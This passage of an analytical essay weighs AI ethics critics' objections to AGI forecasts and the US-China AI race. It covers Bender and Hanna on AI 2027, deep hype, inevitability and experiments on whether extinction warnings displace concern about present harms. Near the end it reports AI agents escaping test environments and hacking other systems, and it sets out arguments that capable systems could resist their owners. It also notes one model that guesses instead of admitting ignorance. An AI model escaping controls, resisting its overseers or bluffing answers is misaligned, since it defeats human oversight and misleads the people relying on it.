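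But the race story doesn't depend on forecasts of imminent AGI. Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI, and David Sacks, the former AI czar, defined victory as the spread of American technology, yet both spoke of a race they meant to win. When DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Sacks said the model showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to drop rules that held American companies back. In a 2023 essay, published a year before Aschenbrenner's, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. He also ridiculed the idea that AI might kill everyone. People who wanted fewer rules didn't need forecasts of AGI, which were in some ways unwelcome because a technology that might escape human control is an obvious candidate for regulation.

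Lobbyists had long said that regulation would let China catch up. The forecasts added a scenario in which even a brief delay could be decisive. Suppose a safety test would delay American companies by one month and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Someone who fears Chinese dominance as much as the catastrophe should accept the test unless the delay raises the chance of Chinese dominance by more than one point. In a commercial rivalry that lasts for decades, a month makes almost no difference to that chance, but it might make a large difference if China is two months behind and an intelligence explosion has begun. A lobbyist could use this scenario to argue against regulation without believing it.

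Companies have begun to combine the two stories. Rendall and colleagues quote an August 2026 essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, whose company has made superintelligence a goal, stresses the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In 2018 he had only asked the Senate not to hold American companies back. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both recommended slowing the rival as well in 2024, and that policy was in American law before either of them wrote.

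The same forecasts can cost the industry money by strengthening the case for regulation. Kokotajlo's group uses its short timelines to argue that the government should restrain the leading companies before they automate their own research, which would be much less urgent if AGI were decades away. An executive who tells investors that superintelligence is two years away and tells Congress that safety rules can wait has to reconcile the two claims.

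## The AI ethics critics' objection to forecasts of superintelligence

Safety researchers who oppose the race mostly accept that companies could build superintelligence, perhaps soon. AI ethics scholars, who study what AI systems do to workers, minorities and the public, often reject that forecast as well as the race. They consider AGI too vague or speculative to plan around. They say forecasts make a choice by a few companies look inevitable, and that fear of future machines distracts from what AI already does in warehouses, police departments and wars. If AGI is a fiction, no country can gain a decisive advantage from it, so the case for racing fails whatever China is doing.

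### Bender and Hanna on *AI 2027*

In April 2025, less than three weeks after the release of *AI 2027*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna spent most of an hour-long podcast reading the scenario aloud and mocking it. This was the AI ethics critics' most direct response to any of the forecasting texts. In *AGI*, Bender and Hanna (2025) call artificial general intelligence "not inevitable nor possibly even real". They treat the scenario as science fiction with invented numbers, and say their aim is to ridicule it rather than debate it.

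Hanna and Bender also find the scenario Sinophobic. Hanna compares the chapter in which China "wakes up" to American anti-immigration propaganda of a century ago. Bender points to footnotes saying the spies may be acting under coercion, and suspects the authors knew the portrayal was offensive. Hanna thinks they wrote for people like Elon Musk and David Sacks, and used the China story that OpenAI had already adopted because it was "the most reliable one". The scenario does cast China as a thief, but it also portrays American leaders as reckless enough to get almost everyone killed. Hanna's guess about the audience seems more plausible, since Kokotajlo later said his team tries to meet policymakers where they are.

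The critics' best point is that *AI 2027* gives too little weight to politics. This is a real gap in a forecast, because workers and voters can slow a technology down. In the scenario, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Hanna, who studies protest, says this would be a small crowd for the city, where opponents of the Iraq War drew 300,000. She adds that people protest about jobs and the economy, not about a technology in isolation, and that the scenario treats the public like background characters in a video game. A listener noticed that it never uses the word "union". After the US elections of November 2026, Bender and Hanna could say that voters had widely rejected AI boosters and new data centres.

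Bender and Hanna describe *AI 2027* as the work of "TESCREALists". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* explains that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym for seven ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they see behind the pursuit of AGI. Bender's evidence is a passage in which the fictional Agent-5 reasons that a short delay in colonising space would lose only a sliver of the reachable universe. She finds it telling that a superintelligent machine reaches the same conclusions as the people who wrote the scenario. Her joke is fair and gives readers a reason to check which other assumptions the writers carried over, but holding odd views about space doesn't make their forecasts about software wrong.

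### Whether AGI is too vague or speculative to forecast

Companies define AGI in very different ways. OpenAI's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on another test, AI that can produce $100 billion in profits, which a popular but technically unremarkable product could pass. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter in the AI Now Institute's report *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), argues that the confusion over definitions and dates makes claims about AGI hard to contest, and that such an abstract and absolute goal ends up taking priority over everything else. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate damage from data centres on the grounds that AI had the best chance of solving climate change.

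People can make precise forecasts about a subject even when the word for it is vague. Economists disagree about what counts as a recession, but they can still forecast output and unemployment. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues predict when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, which is the ability Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion depends on.

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, criticises both Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), an essay for the policy centre Perry World House. He puts the chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", but he takes AGI to mean a single system that exceeds people in every area of thought, which is far more than the forecasts need. He borrows his reason from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay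 thinks they still can't make moral commitments or care how things turn out. He may be right, but machines don't need to care about a task to do it, and can prove a theorem, for example, without caring about the result.

Bender objects to the suggestion, in a footnote to *AI 2027*, that readers can replace "understands" with "behaves as if it understands". She says the two differ because people who know that a chatbot only produces plausible text will read that text differently. She is right about how people should read chatbots, but behaviour is what matters when forecasting what AI will do to jobs or armies.

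Mathematical results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the AI Now Institute's claim, drawn from Bender, the political scientist Henry Farrell and others, that AI can only reflect and remix what people have already made. In May, according to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the famous invariant subspace problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

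In 2025 the AI Now Institute objected that companies measured progress with exams such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are clear and closed-ended. It cited Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks that such exams reward obedient students over original thinkers. The best score on that exam has since risen from 8 per cent to 74 per cent, which by itself wouldn't answer Wolf. The results on open problems are better evidence against his view, because those problems had no known answers. They don't answer a narrower objection that 25 winners of the Fields Medal made in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). The medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that mathematicians solve them for the sake of understanding.

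AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In 2025 Hanna called the idea that AI science had any bearing on real science "really bonkers", and she and Bender scoffed at the scenario's premise that AI would speed up AI research. This speed-up is now happening, although the laboratories haven't yet automated all of that research.

The critics were right that impressive systems can have serious flaws. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know. The AI Now Institute cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates all of the 2026 results, so the researchers should be asked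 again. Superintelligence is still a forecast, but AI has progressed enough that the forecast shouldn't be ridiculed.

### How a promise becomes spending and policy

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how AGI could attract money and political support even if nobody knew what it was. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check the promise now.

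Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty sustains the promise of AGI. Four uncertainties concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. Five more concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Executives fill these gaps with what the paper calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined machines that they describe in blog posts, testimony and technical papers as if they were nearly real. These fictions appeal to venture capitalists, who look for companies with no profits and a small chance of enormous returns. Their money pays for data centres and researchers, and the visible progress of ordinary AI makes the promise of AGI more believable. Governments then begin to treat the companies as strategic assets. The paper's examples include the $40 billion that OpenAI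 raised in April 2025 and Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project that President Trump endorsed as a way to stay ahead in the AI race.

The argument is theoretical and draws mainly on what AGI's promoters have said. It includes no evidence tying any investment to a particular statement, and no estimate of how much investors would have spent on the prospect of selling chatbots and coding tools. It also applies poorly to the short-timeline texts. *AI 2027* gives dates and numbers that anyone can check, and its authors have published their errors. Altman's 2024 remark that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away is a much better example of a promise with no clear deadline.

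The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s to produce general advances in AI, partly because Americans feared that Japan would dominate the field. The programme failed even by its own standards. Fear of a foreign rival can evidently persuade a government to fund speculative AI, but the failure also counts against the idea that money alone makes such prophecies come true.

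*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a similar loop with more evidence. (This is Shuxian Liu, not the Yi-Ling Liu who wrote for Transformer.) It compares how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 in the months after its release in January 2025. DeepSeek had used H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. American officials saw R1 as evidence that the controls leaked. Chinese state media said it had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold China back. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

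In Liu and Widder's account, claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which then serve as proof of the race. American controls produced the weaker chip, the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with it, and officials took its success as a reason for more controls. If DeepSeek had failed, they could have said that the controls were working, so either result could have supported the policy. American officials also concluded that the country had to build data centres faster, even though DeepSeek's R1 model seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals.

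Liu and Widder conclude that the race is "not a fact that the commentary describes". This claim is too strong for the contest over chips, where the restrictions are real and, by Liu and Widder's own account, became facts that each government has to deal with. The claim is closer to the truth for a race to AGI, though their study of how people talked about DeepSeek can't settle what Chinese leaders were planning.

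### Whether forecasts make a choice look inevitable

The AI Now Institute says that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability". The belief that if one company doesn't build it, another will gives governments an excuse to do nothing. James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the fullest case in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for Noema magazine. He observes that since the mid-20th century, people have promised human-level AI within about 20 years. He thinks the date stays near enough to justify huge investments but far enough away that nobody has to answer for them. A race with China adds pressure by making restraint start to look unpatriotic.

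Past predictions have failed, but not every forecast date has slipped. Belsunces Gonçalves mentions that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds in 2011 of AGI by 2028. Fifteen years later, that date looks, if anything, less extreme. Since the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026, its date has been getting closer.

The charge of inevitability only partly fits *AI 2027*. Its plot depends on a vote that could go either way, but the vote decides only whether to continue with one dangerous model, and companies build superintelligence soon afterwards in both endings. Max Harms, writing for MIRI, considered the race ending "the only realistic path presented". He meant that as a warning, but a reader who hears only that disaster is the realistic outcome could easily give up. *Plan A*, in which governments choose to wait, answers the critics better than anything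 in the original scenario.

The critics' first two premises are in tension. If nobody can build AGI, there is no choice about building it, and the main danger is wasted money. If people can choose, AGI must be possible, and forecasts of what happens when nobody stops it are worth having. O'Sullivan avoids the problem by saying that his argument doesn't depend on whether AGI arrives. He wants the public, not a few executives, to decide what kinds of AI to build, and that demand becomes more urgent if the forecasters are right.

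### Whether future risks displace present harms

In the third part of his case, "the abandoned present", O'Sullivan argues that debates about hypothetical machines push current harms into the background. Amazon uses handheld devices to set warehouse workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and help dismiss those who fall behind. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at images of child abuse and violence so that AI can learn to filter them, and many suffer psychological trauma. Police use facial recognition to identify protesters. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made much the same argument, and *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to it. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the term "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones.

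In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on 10,800 people in three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated the risks. The table shows the effect of reading the existential risk headlines compared with reading nothing.

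| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

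Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their significance levels for the large number of hypotheses they tested. Alarming headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't reliably make them less worried about anything else. The only sign of displacement was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which the larger third experiment did not replicate. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, cites the result as evidence that worrying about one danger from AI usually makes people worry more about the others.

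The experiments test only part of the critics' claim. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics are concerned with years of coverage. A person can also rate every risk highly, but parliaments and foundations have to choose among risks because their time and money are limited. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes herself concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

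As evidence about institutions, O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's executive order on AI placed its firmest obligations on the largest models, and that Britain set up a taskforce for extreme risks. But he concedes that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, and Biden's order also covered civil rights and labour. In Washington, at least, efforts to address extreme risks and present harms seem to have succeeded and failed together. President Trump ended protections of both kinds when he revoked the order in January 2025, and the failed moratorium on state AI laws would have blocked rules on either.

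Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is also awkward for the critics, because a company whose leaders talk constantly about future catastrophic risks was penalized for trying to limit present dangers. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

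The displacement claim is more plausible when critics apply it to the race itself. In the AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says that the industry uses the arms race to "avert safety and security scrutiny" of military AI. A general who fears losing to China has a reason to rush a targeting system through its tests. Lindsay worries that excitement about AGI hides ordinary military problems, such as commanders who expect too much of AI and end up in long wars that it can't win for them. Neither critic measures the displacement, but both describe a direct conflict between speed and care, whereas people can worry about extinction and warehouse workers at the same time.

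The focus on extinction may also weaken the campaign for regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and warnings about extinction had the least. Safety organisations might therefore win more support for regulation by moving money from public warnings about extinction to messages about children.

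### Common ground, and the dispute over losing control

The two camps want some of the same policies. O'Sullivan wants developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and countries to agree on limits to the most dangerous research. Many safety researchers would support both proposals. Both camps also oppose racing and fear concentrated power. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best AIs, about ten minds could "get to decide almost everything". O'Sullivan has a similar fear about a small group of technologists.

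Bender and Hanna don't want the alliance. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on existential risk with Max Tegmark, who had opposed the race with China since 2024. *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) treated the panel as a descent into "doomerism". In November, Bender and Hanna complained that leading Democrats were listening to "AI safety" grifters. The AI Now Institute gives a reason for such hostility, arguing that warnings about all-powerful AI advertise the product and feed the belief that the United States must keep it from China. That criticism fits Aschenbrenner well but is unfair to people who want both countries to stop.

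The underlying disagreement is about whether people could lose control of AI at all. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would come up with the idea of domination and make it its purpose. Safety researchers reply that a capable system could resist its owners while pursuing an ordinary goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. By 2026 there was some evidence on this point. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. These incidents fall far short of taking over the world, but they make loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction.

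The disagreement affects which laws each side wants. Ethics critics mostly want rules about how employers, police and armies use AI. These rules would not cover a model that a company keeps inside its own laboratory, which is where the disaster in *AI 2027* begins. Safety researchers want governments to inspect the training and internal use of the largest models, but those inspections would not reveal how a warehouse treats its workers.
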